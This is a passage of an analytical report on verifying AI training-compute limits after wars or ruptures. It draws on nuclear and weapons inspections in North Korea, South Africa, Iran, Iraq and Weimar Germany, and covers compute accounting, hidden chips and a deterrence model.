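Enrichment plants, which raise the share of uranium-235, leave behind depleted uranium called tails. A tonne of tails could result from making 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kilograms of reactor fuel. Fetter proposed distinguishing the two cases by measuring another isotope, uranium-234. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails is 10 to 12 per cent higher after weapons-grade production. But the uranium-234 content of natural ore also varies by more than 10 per cent, so inspectors have to know the isotopic composition of the uranium the plant started with.

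*Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) tests a different trace, the damage that uranium's radiation does to PTFE (Teflon). Heat measurements on irradiated samples could detect the damage expected in a plant's equipment after the plant had enriched enough uranium for one weapon.

### What the errors mean in weapons

Fetter expected to estimate a reactor's plutonium production to within about 10 per cent. *Verifiable Declarations of Fissile Material Stocks* (Podvig, Diakov and colleagues, 2017) gives a standard error below 2 per cent for graphite reactors, or 3 to 7 per cent after allowing for losses when the plutonium was extracted. At 4 kilograms per weapon, an error of 7 per cent would be less than one weapon for North Korea, which has perhaps 35 kilograms of plutonium. The United States has about 95 tonnes, so an error of 3 to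 7 per cent would be roughly 700 to 1,700 weapons.

The problem is worse for uranium. Podvig and colleagues calculate that a 1 per cent error in estimates of American or Russian production of highly enriched uranium would equal enough material for 400 to 600 weapons. In *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, Göttsche (2024) assumes errors of 10 per cent for North Korea's plutonium and 20 per cent for its enriched uranium, which together equal enough material for about seven warheads.

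Physical evidence is also less precise when records are missing. In Jung and Göttsche's simulations of Yongbyon, the error was 3.4 per cent if inspectors knew fairly well how long each load of fuel had stayed in the reactor, and 8.4 per cent if they knew only a wide range.

Newer methods therefore combine the state's declaration with measurements. Inspectors start with a range of possible histories, simulate the waste each would have left, and give more weight to the histories that fit the samples. Göttsche simulated a state that declared one production campaign from 10 years ago and hid another from 30 years ago, with waste from both mixed in one tank. The method used five isotopes to recover the age of the hidden campaign and how long its fuel had been in the reactor. Treating the declared campaign as true cut the uncertainty about the hidden one by 30 to 50 per cent.

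*Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche, 2024) used a similar method to identify which of three reactor types had produced a sample, and was right in 598 of 600 cases. However, the same computer models produced the samples and analysed them, so real waste would be a harder test.

### North Korea, 1992

In 1992, North Korea gave its first declaration of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to build them. According to Göttsche, North Korea declared that it had extracted plutonium only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods, and that the rest of the reactor's first load of fuel was still inside. It showed inspectors the plutonium, a sample of less than 100 grams.

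The inspectors took samples of the extracted plutonium and of the waste, and measured the share of plutonium-240, which increases the longer fuel stays in a reactor. Extraction always leaves a little plutonium in the waste, so the shares should have matched if both samples had come from the same fuel. Plutonium-240 made up 2.4 per cent of the extracted plutonium but about 2.25 per cent of the plutonium in the waste, so some of the waste must have come from other fuel.

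The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms of undeclared plutonium, using additional fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, fuel from a smaller Soviet-supplied reactor, or both. The samples did not show which, or exactly how much. In early 1993, the agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected more waste was hidden. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994, it unloaded the Yongbyon reactor's fuel without recording where each rod had been, which destroyed much of the remaining evidence of the reactor's history.

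A few samples were enough to disprove the declaration, but to find out what had actually happened, inspectors needed access that North Korea could withhold. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* notes that inspectors learn nothing from such methods if they lose access after the plutonium is made but before they can take measurements.

### South Africa after 1991

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and wanted inspectors to believe its declaration. The IAEA set out to check whether South Africa had declared all of its enriched uranium. The main question was how much a pilot plant at Pelindaba had made between 1978 and 1989.

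According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the inspectors asked for accounting records, past estimates of missing material, and data on imports and on the plant's electricity use since 1980, as well as the plant's operating logs. The rules required states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors checked random entries across the whole period and looked closely at periods when production rose or fell. The electricity data, equipment logs and product registers agreed with one another and with the declared output.

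However, the plant's uranium-235 accounts did not balance. All the uranium-235 that entered should have left as product or tails, but the operators had never measured the tails properly because the tails were worth little money. According to Göttsche, this made the amount of uranium-235 in the enriched product uncertain by 526 kilograms, enough for about 21 warheads at 25 kilograms each. The actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of that uncertainty.

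In March 1993, South Africa's president revealed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before inspections began. By then, the government had destroyed most of the classified documents about them. A year earlier, inspectors had visited an air force site in the Kalahari desert and found no evidence of nuclear testing. After the announcement, they learned that engineers had dug two shafts there for underground tests, which South Africa never carried out.

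This surprise did not invalidate the uranium account because the state had melted down the weapons' cores and returned the uranium to the declared stock. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how inspectors compared the dismantling records with the uranium accounts and went through many thousands of plant records. They explained most of the discrepancy and judged the declared amount consistent with what the plant could have made. Göttsche adds that they could state that all the highly enriched uranium was accounted for only after measuring the waste more fully, which took several more years.

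South Africa's programme was small, and the state opened every site that inspectors asked to see. Even so, the electricity records and physical stock could show only how much uranium the plant had made. Without the president's announcement, inspectors might not have learned that some of it had been in weapons for years.

### Traces of a training run

Computation leaves no physical trace comparable to the boron in a reactor's graphite, which inspectors can use to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has produced. A chip that has performed 10^22 operations of forbidden training looks the same as one that has spent as long answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to rely on less specific evidence.

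| Evidence | What it could reveal | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Records of chips made, sold and installed | How much computing the prover could have done | Ordinary business records, but no treaty has tested them |
| Electricity and cooling records | When a known site was running | Used for uranium enrichment in South Africa, untested for AI treaties |
| Satellite images | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Demonstrated for large sites, unreliable for small ones |
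| Wear in chips and drives | How long the hardware was in use | Demonstrated for detecting used parts, conjecture for identifying training |
| Surviving models | The latest events in their training data, and some of the documents | Partly demonstrated, but conjecture for estimating compute |
| People | What they saw or did | Long precedent, unpredictable results |

Nuclear monitoring provides a precedent for observing production from a distance. Podvig and colleagues describe how sensors on aircraft and the ground tracked krypton-85, a gas that escapes when a state extracts plutonium from spent fuel, to estimate worldwide plutonium production. A data centre emits no signal as specific as this, and Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

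### Worn hardware

Transistors slow down slightly with use, and electronics firms can use this to detect used chips sold as new. Inspectors might use the same effect to challenge a claim that a rack of chips had stood idle for a year. But no one seems to have demonstrated a way to work out from a chip's wear how many operations it ran, let alone what they were for.

Solid-state drives look more promising because they count the data written to them and each write slightly wears their memory cells, but a large cluster could spread that wear thinly. On the earlier storage figures, a forbidden 29-day run that saved a 4-terabyte snapshot every 83 minutes would write about 2 petabytes. If each eight-chip server has 30 terabytes of built-in storage, the example cluster has 375 petabytes. Spread evenly, the snapshots would add less than 1 per cent of one complete overwrite to drives built to survive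 hundreds or thousands. Saving everything on a few dozen drives would make the wear more visible, but the prover could throw those drives away.

### Surviving models

A state that breaks the limit presumably wants to keep the resulting model, so inspectors might find a copy or obtain one from a defector. If the model's answers include details of events from the fourteenth month of the break, some of its training took place after them. This does not date the whole training run, because the prover could have updated an older model. Inspectors could also apply Choi and colleagues' memory test to documents they suspect the prover used in training.

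Estimating how much compute went into the model is harder. A common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 405 billion weights would take 3 × 10^25 operations on about 12 trillion tokens, and 10^26 on about 41 trillion. The model file would be the same size in both cases, so inspectors would have to infer the amount of training from the model's abilities.

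A model's abilities are a poor guide to how much compute was used to train it, because training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year. Over 18 months, it would fall about fivefold, so matching a model that took 10^26 operations before the break would take only about 2 × 10^25. Any of the three declared runs in the example would be large enough to do this. An unexpectedly capable model would therefore give inspectors a reason to investigate but would not prove a violation.

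Finding the model may also be difficult. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. An 810-gigabyte model, by contrast, fits on one ordinary drive and emits no radiation.

### People who took part

Staff can reveal things that leave no physical trace, such as why a team stopped working on its declared project for a month. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the methods closest to being ready, because they need no new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people knew about the violation, how loyal they are, and how well they can lie.

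The more people who know about a hidden run, the more likely it is that someone will tell the inspectors. If 200 people knew and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of telling them, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and war could make staff more loyal or more afraid. A state may also need fewer accomplices as AI systems take over more of the work of training models.

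Inspectors should interview staff separately and compare their accounts with the electricity records and invoices. A witness could be mistaken or have a grudge, but may also know where to find a document or a server that proves their account.

### An upper limit from chips and time

Inspectors have to start from the prover's resources to work out the most it could have left out of its declaration. Compute accounting is therefore the main answer to the completeness problem, though it is less precise than repeating a training step.

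Podvig and colleagues describe the equivalent balance for nuclear material. The stock that a state still holds should equal everything it produced minus what it used in tests, lost to waste or put to other purposes. For a cluster, the balance is

unexplained operations = N × s × u × t − checked work

where N is the number of chips, s is each chip's peak speed, u is the share of that speed it achieves, and t is the time. The example's 100,000 chips, at 10^15 operations per second and 40 per cent use, could perform about 1.9 × 10^27 operations in 18 months. If inspectors cannot explain a tenth of that, the gap is 1.9 × 10^26, nearly twice the treaty's limit. As with the operator's registry, they would have to explain about 95 per cent to rule out a forbidden run.

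That is about as precise as the best nuclear estimates, but inspectors would have to reach it without a physical constant like the one for how readily boron absorbs neutrons. The share u is especially uncertain. If inspectors assumed 40 per cent and the prover's engineers reached 45, the calculation would miss 2.4 × 10^26 operations. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones could roughly double the peak speed. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable use of a cluster as an open research problem.

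Electricity records can narrow down what the cluster could have been doing. On Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, it would draw about 100 megawatts, or 70 gigawatt-hours over 29 days. Bills or grid data showing that consumption would contradict a prover's claim that the chips were off that month. Even if no meters were installed in advance for the treaty, the power company, the grid operator and the firms that supplied generator fuel may still have such records. A government could order all of them to falsify their data, but the false figures would have to be consistent with the output of the power stations and the demand of everyone else on the grid.

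The records help much less if the prover says that the chips were serving customers. Inspectors cannot tell from an electricity bill whether chips were used for training or other heavy work, just as they cannot tell from graphite whether a reactor made plutonium or tritium. They would then have to estimate the work done for customers from invoices, payments and whatever logs the customers kept. Nuclear accountants have also struggled to estimate where material went. In 1996, the United States estimated that 3.4 tonnes of its plutonium had gone into waste, but Göttsche reports that later assessments put the figure at 12.7 tonnes.

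### Hidden and scattered chips

All these calculations depend on N, which would not include a secret data centre. As the first section showed, a site of about 5,300 chips could pass 10^26 operations during the break and still be too small for satellites to find reliably.

Baker's review of nuclear inspections shows the risk of relying on declarations. Before the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. The stronger system that followed has had no known major failure, but it relies on tips from intelligence agencies and the right to visit suspicious places, neither of which replaces accounting for the nuclear material itself.

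Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips at the factory and follow them to their owners. If tracking were interrupted, they would take the number of chips the prover had at the start of the break, add those it made or imported during the break, subtract exports and losses, and compare the result with the number they found.

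The count would have to be very accurate. If the prover owned a million chips, 5,300 would be about half of 1 per cent. The United States' plutonium records differ from its measured stock by 2.4 tonnes, or about 2.5 per cent. Chips should be easier to count than plutonium, since they have serial numbers and do not leave residue in pipes. But a prover with its own chip factories could produce an undeclared batch during the break. A silicon wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, so 5,300 chips would take roughly 90 wafers if every chip worked. Large factories process tens of thousands of wafers a month.

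The prover could also move several thousand chips to a bunker and report them as war losses. Podvig and colleagues note that removals from a nuclear stockpile are often harder to verify than production because most leave no physical evidence. Destroyed servers leave wreckage, so inspectors could ask to see it and presume that chips reported lost without any remains still exist. This would give an honest prover a reason to keep the wreckage.

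The hidden chips could be split among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that better distributed training methods could let many sites of, say, 5,000 chips work together on one large run, so inspectors may have to monitor quite small data centres. Ten sites with 530 chips each would draw only about half a megawatt per site. Slow links between the sites would waste some of the chips' capacity, but if that halved their output, the prover would need only twice as many chips.

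More efficient training weakens the account further. With the fivefold improvement assumed above, about 1,000 hidden chips could train a model with abilities that would have taken 5,300 chips at the start of the break. The run would use fewer than 10^26 operations, so it might not break the limit. If the treaty's purpose was to prevent those abilities, inspectors would have to explain about 99 per cent of the known cluster's capacity instead of 95 per cent, and find hidden groups of chips a fifth as large.

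## What happened when inspectors returned after a war or rupture?

Inspectors have had to work out what states did with weapons while nobody outside was watching, though none has yet returned to a data centre after a war. In Iran, the inspectors' cameras recorded part of the period they missed, but the state kept the recordings. Iraq destroyed weapons in secret and could not document the destruction. After 1919, Germany let inspectors in but warned factories before they came and did some of the forbidden work abroad.

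### Iran's sealed recordings

The 2015 nuclear deal let the IAEA use cameras and meters in Iran that the country's basic safeguards agreement did not require. Some cameras covered the workshops that make rotor tubes and bellows, parts of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying with it. In February 2021, a new Iranian law ended the extra monitoring.

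Two days before the monitoring was due to end, the IAEA and Iran reached a temporary understanding for up to three months. It was meant to let the agency resume full verification if Iran returned to the deal, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). The equipment would keep running, but the agency would not see what it recorded. Iran's atomic energy organisation said the recordings would be kept only in Iran. Iran would share them if all sanctions were lifted within three months, and otherwise it would erase them "forever", Press TV (2021) reported.

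The arrangement with Iran is the closest any state has come to the delayed verification described in earlier sections, because the recorders were in place before the rupture and the evidence was to stay sealed until relations improved. But the published terms did not provide for a copy to be kept abroad, and Iran used the recordings to bargain, tying their release to sanctions relief.

The talks produced no deal. Iran extended the arrangement by a month in May, then stopped answering the IAEA's letters about it. By September, the agency had only informal indications that its equipment had kept running after 24 June. Iran's ambassador to the agency called keeping the recordings a "political decision" meant to help the talks, according to The Iran Primer.

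On 23 June 2021, an incident that Iran blamed on sabotage damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, where the IAEA had four cameras. Iran removed the cameras and showed them to inspectors in September. One was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors sealed the storage media from three of the cameras without examining them, but the fourth's storage medium and recording unit were missing. An Iranian official said that the sabotage had destroyed the storage device too, according to Tasnim News Agency's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site*. The IAEA had no way to check this, but it would not have needed to if a copy of the recordings had been held abroad.

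The recorders also needed maintenance. Under the IAEA's standard practice, equipment that does not regularly send data to the agency's headquarters must be serviced at least every three months. At that rate, the recorders in the running example would need five visits during the 18-month break. In September 2021, Iran agreed to let inspectors replace the storage media, which would stay in the country under IAEA and Iranian seals. Two weeks later, the IAEA reported that inspectors had serviced the equipment everywhere except Karaj, where Iran had refused them entry. When Iran allowed new cameras there in December, the agency could not rule out that the workshop had been producing in the meantime.

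### How the recordings lost their value

In June 2022, the IAEA's board censured Iran over a separate investigation into undeclared nuclear material. Iran had the agency remove 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment. The Arms Control Association notes that Iran had promised to hand over the recordings if the parties restored the nuclear deal, but they never did. The storage period had lasted 472 days, almost as long as the break in the running example.

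The IAEA at first hoped to re-establish full continuity of knowledge, meaning an unbroken account of what Iran had made. In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), it acknowledged that the loss of data at Karaj had ruled this out for rotor tubes and bellows. It still thought it could check Iran's declarations against the surviving recordings, provided the cameras were back within three to four weeks. After a longer interruption, it would need much stricter measures.

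By September 2022, the IAEA expected "considerable challenges" in confirming Iran's declared centrifuge inventory, even if Iran handed over every recording and all were complete and accurate. In 2023, the agency installed cameras at workshops in Isfahan, again without access to their data. In 2025, it concluded that it could never restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

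A later gap in monitoring could make good recordings less useful, because the agency wanted to know how many centrifuges Iran had in total. That total depends on how many Iran made in every month, so one unwatched month makes it uncertain from then on. The International Crisis Group reported that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, had warned in June 2022 that no one could enter a new agreement without knowing the baseline.

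A count of AI chips would have the same weakness, but checking a cap on the size of a training run would be less affected. If the records for the first ten months of a break are sound, they remain evidence about those months whatever happened afterwards. They could still lose some value, because a state could begin a run in a documented month, describe it as something else, and finish it once the recorders were off.

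### After the strikes of June 2025

Until June 2025, inspectors could still visit Iran's enrichment plants under the basic safeguards agreement, so they knew much more about its uranium than about its centrifuges. On 13 June, Israel began a bombing campaign that the United States later joined. The IAEA stopped its inspections that day, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

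The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the strikes began, and had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. For the last few weeks before the strikes, the agency relied on Iran's information and the plants' past operating records. This worked because the unobserved period was short and the plants' production rate was known. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that by September the agency had also lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium.

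The strikes may also have destroyed evidence. In 2022, inspectors took down their cameras at the Tehran Research Centre and two workshops in Isfahan, but left them and their recordings there under seal. In 2025, bombs hit a building at the Tehran centre and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan. The agency's account of the damage does not mention the recordings. Storing escrowed AI records at the data centre they describe would be a mistake, because an enemy has the same reasons to bomb both.

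A state expecting air raids has good reason to disperse its most valuable equipment, but so does a state that wants to hide some of it. As the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and would explain them in due time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. An AI power would probably disperse its chips too if it expected air raids. Unless it recorded each move at the time, an honest state would later have trouble showing that it had moved them for protection.

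Diplomacy has not restored access. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement terminated in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution. In February 2026, Iran called normal safeguards legally untenable and inconsistent with its security. The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of that month. During the period covered by the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June, inspectors reached only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. They had no access to ten other declared facilities that the 2025 strikes had left undamaged, so bomb damage alone does not explain the lack of inspections.

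By 13 November 2026, 17 months after the first strikes, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had still not returned to any of the Iranian nuclear sites bombed in 2025. They have never inspected the new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. They planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

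Iran's latest argument for refusing inspections is that it cannot discuss them while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. It has also stressed that its information must stay confidential, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The argument may be a pretext, but an honest state could make it too. Inspectors who locate the surviving uranium would also be identifying what to bomb next, and the same would be true of surviving chips.

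### Iraq's undocumented destruction

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to let a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), supervise their destruction. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq declared only some of its chemical weapons and missiles, and denied having a biological weapons programme. That summer, with inspectors already in the country, it secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared.

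In March 1992, Iraq admitted that it had secretly destroyed missiles and chemical weapons. This claim was mostly true but hard to prove, because Iraq could not produce adequate records of what it had destroyed. It continued to deny its biological weapons programme for three more years.

Foreign suppliers' records helped to end Iraq's denial that it had made biological agents. UNSCOM found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, and could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. Hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that amount. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, though not that it had put them in weapons. Iraq did not control the sellers' invoices, just as the accused party in a dispute about AI might not control chipmakers' sales records.

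In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq's government, presumably expecting him to reveal everything, led inspectors to a chicken farm he owned. They found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents, along with microfilm and computer disks. Iraq blamed Kamel for hiding them, and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

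The documents filled many gaps but also proved that Iraq had kept detailed records while claiming to have none. UNSCOM noticed that some kinds of records were missing from the boxes and suspected that Iraq had selected what to hand over. With a timestamped list of hashes from 1991, inspectors could have detected whether any listed document was missing.

Kamel also told inspectors that he had ordered all the chemical and biological weapons destroyed, and that nothing remained. This was largely correct, but he had run the concealment for years, and inspectors could not end their investigation on the word of one defector. They used the parts of his account that they could check against documents.

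### Missiles and anthrax

UNSCOM's ability to confirm the secret destruction depended on what had been left behind. Iraq had bought 819 Scud-type missiles from the Soviet Union and said it had secretly destroyed 85 of them. Inspectors dug up the wreckage, identified engine remains from 83 of the 85, and compared them with records of deliveries and launches. In its January 1999 report, UNSCOM judged that it had effectively accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles.

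Anthrax was much harder to verify. Iraq declared that it had made about 8,500 litres and said workers had treated the remaining stock with chemicals and poured it into the ground. UNSCOM could not confirm how much Iraq had made or how much it had poured away. In 2003, Iraq proposed measuring what was left in the soil. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that his experts were not very hopeful that they could work out the quantities so many years later, and that they still needed documents and testimony from the staff involved.

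UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNMOVIC's did not arrive until November 2002. In under four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its chemical or biological weapons programmes. But questions left over from 1991 remained. In March 2003, UNMOVIC still presumed that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had survived, because it calculated that Iraq could have made more than it declared, and UNMOVIC had no proof that all of it was gone.

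A genuine record could even make matters worse for Iraq. In 1998, an inspector found an air force document that listed the chemical bombs dropped during the war with Iran, and Iraqi officials took it from her. Iraq handed the document over in late 2002. It listed 13,000 bombs, but Iraq had declared using 19,500. Blix told the Security Council that the missing 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Either poor wartime bookkeeping or a hidden stockpile could explain the difference. Returning inspectors might face the same uncertainty if a state's list of chips lost in air raids did not match its military's damage reports.

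The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Their search team, the Iraq Survey Group, then had advantages no earlier inspectors had, including control of the country, captured archives and senior officials in custody. In its 2004 report, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no significant programme to make new chemical or biological weapons when the invasion began. Troops found chemical shells left over from before 1991, so Iraq's declarations were not entirely accurate. Even the Survey Group could say only that Iraq had probably destroyed the anthrax.

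Its later findings suggest why the scientists' story had never fully matched the evidence. They had dumped some of the anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces, and hid this from the UN because they feared what he would do to them. The inspectors were right that parts of the account were false, but the scientists were concealing an embarrassing method of disposal rather than a surviving weapon. Engineers in an AI programme might similarly falsify a log to hide a serious mistake from their superiors. Returning inspectors would then find a record that failed its checks even though the state had kept to the limit.

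### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. The victors created the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission to check the limits on land forces, and it had several hundred officers at its peak. Separate commissions covered the navy and air force.

The commission was in a strong position by modern standards. Allied troops occupied the Rhineland, and the treaty gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Germany. The inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 30,000 artillery pieces and over 4 million rifles. The commission removed most of the heavy weapons, which are difficult to hide in large numbers.

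The inspectors did much less well with everything that depended on German records or cooperation. They worked through a German liaison organisation, whose officers accompanied them and could warn a barracks or factory that they were coming. They also lacked a baseline. In September 1922, the Allies listed five unfinished tasks, including obtaining documents on how much war material Germany had held at the armistice and produced since. Without those figures, inspectors could count the weapons destroyed but could not work out how many were left.

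French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 to enforce reparations payments, and Germany largely stopped cooperating with inspections. The commission could not begin a general inspection until September 1924, about 20 months later. It reported many violations, including hidden arms, militarised police and a disguised general staff. The Allies responded by delaying their withdrawal from the Cologne area, which had been due in January 1925.

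Some of the most important violations took place outside Germany, where the commission could not inspect. The aircraft maker Junkers built planes near Moscow with secret funding from the German army. From 1925, German pilots trained at Lipetsk in Soviet Russia, and the army later tested tanks near Kazan. A company in The Hague, owned by German shipyards and supported by the German navy, designed submarines that other countries built and tested, so even a perfect inspection of German shipyards in the 1920s would have found no submarines. When Germany openly began building submarines again in 1935, it already had proven designs.

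The Russian work became public through people involved in it. Junkers fell out with the army over money and sent members of the German parliament a memorandum about the arrangement. The *Manchester Guardian* published the story in December 1926, and the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann denounced the army's secret dealings in a speech to parliament. The government fell the next day, but the inspectors still left on schedule at the end of January 1927. The flying school at Lipetsk stayed open until 1933. In 1931, a German court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to prison for publishing an article about secret military aviation.

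An AI developer could move its work abroad far more easily than Junkers did, because its engineers could log in to an ally's data centre from their own country. The records from its own cluster would be correct and complete but would contain nothing about the training run abroad. Inspectors might find traces in payments, network traffic between the two countries, or a finished model that matched none of the declared checkpoints.

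### Comparing the three cases

| | Iran, since 2021 | Iraq, 1991–2003 | Germany, 1919–1927 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the records? | Iran, with the monitoring data under seal | Iraq, which handed many over in 1995 | Germany |
| Who controlled access? | Iran | Iraq, under sanctions and threats of force | Germany, with Allied troops in the Rhineland |
| How long was the gap? | 17 months at bombed sites by November 2026, and over five years at centrifuge workshops | Nearly four years, from 1998 to 2002 | About 20 months, from 1923 to 1924 |
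| Could an honest state have cleared itself? | Perhaps in early 2022, by releasing the recordings, but no longer for centrifuges | Largely for missiles, but not for anthrax | Largely for heavy weapons at home, but not for work abroad |

The entries in the last row are judgements, and for Germany the question is hypothetical because the state was cheating. Three well-known disputes also can't show how often delayed verification would succeed, and nobody has assembled a representative set of cases. South Africa persuaded inspectors within a few years, while North Korea's first declaration failed within months.

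All three inspected states held the evidence and could delay handing it over. Inspectors lost information because of the delays, even when the state eventually complied. Iraq's documents reached inspectors four years late, after the people who wrote them had told several false stories. By 2025, the agency could not have counted Iran's centrifuges even if Iran had released every surviving recording.

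The inspected state also had to trust the inspectors. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover for eavesdropping on Saddam's security services. Iraq had long accused the commission of spying, and the reports helped end it. Its replacement, UNMOVIC, employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Evaluation computers that reveal only whether a record passes would protect against spying more reliably than changing who employs the inspectors, but they would not hide a site's location from the people who visit it.

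### What does not carry over to AI

Germany and Iraq had lost wars, and the victors could occupy territory or maintain sanctions until inspectors got answers. Two AI powers might end a war without a clear winner. Each side's inspectors would then return only if the other agreed. Iran is closer to this case, although its opponents can bomb it at much less risk than they could bomb a nuclear-armed rival.

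The missiles Iraq destroyed left engines in the ground, and its anthrax left at least traces in the soil. A training run leaves no such remains, so inspectors could not make up for missing logs by digging. On the other hand, Iraqi clerks wrote their records by hand for their own purposes, and nobody committed to the contents at the time. A data centre can record its work automatically and commit to the records every day. If Iraq had done the equivalent in 1991, inspectors would at least have known that its account of the destruction dated from that year and was not invented in 1995.

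Proving that something no longer exists would be harder with AI than it was for Iraq. A state that admitted training a forbidden model might offer to delete it in front of inspectors. They could watch the state erase one copy, but deletion would leave no wreckage to count, and they would have no total to check against because the state could have made any number of copies beforehand.

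## Would the prospect of later inspection deter cheating during a war?

A state at war has to decide whether to cheat long before anyone can open its records. It will hold back only if the penalty it expects later outweighs what it could gain now. In the simplest model, the state cheats if

G > q × p × δ^T × L

where G is its gain from the violation and L is the penalty if inspectors prove it. The chance that an inspection ever takes place is q, and the chance that it finds the violation is p. T is the number of years until the penalty. The discount factor δ is the weight the government gives to a loss one year away, compared with the same loss today.

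Suppose the inspection has a 0.5 chance of happening (q) and a 0.9 chance of detecting cheating if it does (p). Suppose also that the discount factor (δ) is 0.9 per period and the delay (T) is 4 periods, which allows for the rest of the war, negotiating access and examining the records. Then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9^4 = 0.295, so the penalty must be about 3.4 times the gain from cheating to deter it. Doubt about whether the inspection will happen doubles the penalty needed, the delay multiplies it by 1.5, and imperfect detection multiplies it by only 1.1.

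| Assumption changed | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 |
| Inspection always finds the violation (p = 1) | 3.0 |
| Delay of 18 months instead of four years | 2.6 |
| Government discounts the future more (δ = 0.7) | 9.3 |
| Inspection very likely (q = 0.9) | 1.9 |
| Inspection very unlikely (q = 0.1) | 17 |

Most of the techniques in earlier sections raise p, which is already high in this example. In a war between great powers, q matters most because it could be close to zero. Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency measures a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired three years later. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names the war as one of the main obstacles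 to extending it. American inspectors have not returned, so a Russian official who assumed in 2023 that they might never do so would have been right so far.

Splitting the key to the records among custodians would raise q somewhat, because enough of them acting together could open the registry without the prover's consent, though they could not give inspectors access to the data centre.

Cheating can also lower q, the chance that inspectors get in, by helping the cheater win. Suppose a state expects a 20 per cent chance of victory, 60 per cent of stalemate and 20 per cent of defeat. Inspectors would never get in after a victory, but they would have a 60 per cent chance after a stalemate and 70 per cent after a defeat, so q is 0.5. If a forbidden model changed the chances of victory, stalemate and defeat to 60, 30 and 10 per cent, q would fall to 0.25 and the penalty would have to be 6.8 times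 the gain to deter cheating.

False accusations also weaken deterrence. If inspectors would catch a cheating state with probability p and wrongly condemn an honest one with probability f, cheating raises the risk of punishment by only p − f. If f is 0.2, which is conceivable after a war that has damaged many records, the penalty has to be 4.4 times the gain from cheating to deter it.

### Covert adversaries

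Cryptographers have studied a similar calculation. They used to design protocols either for participants who follow the rules but try to learn secrets, or for participants who will do anything to cheat. Aumann and Lindell (2009), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added a third kind of participant, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought this described many companies and governments, which fear embarrassment and loss of reputation.

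A protocol designed for covert adversaries guarantees that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε, called the deterrence factor, but it does not prevent cheating. In the inequality above, ε corresponds to q × p, or 0.45.

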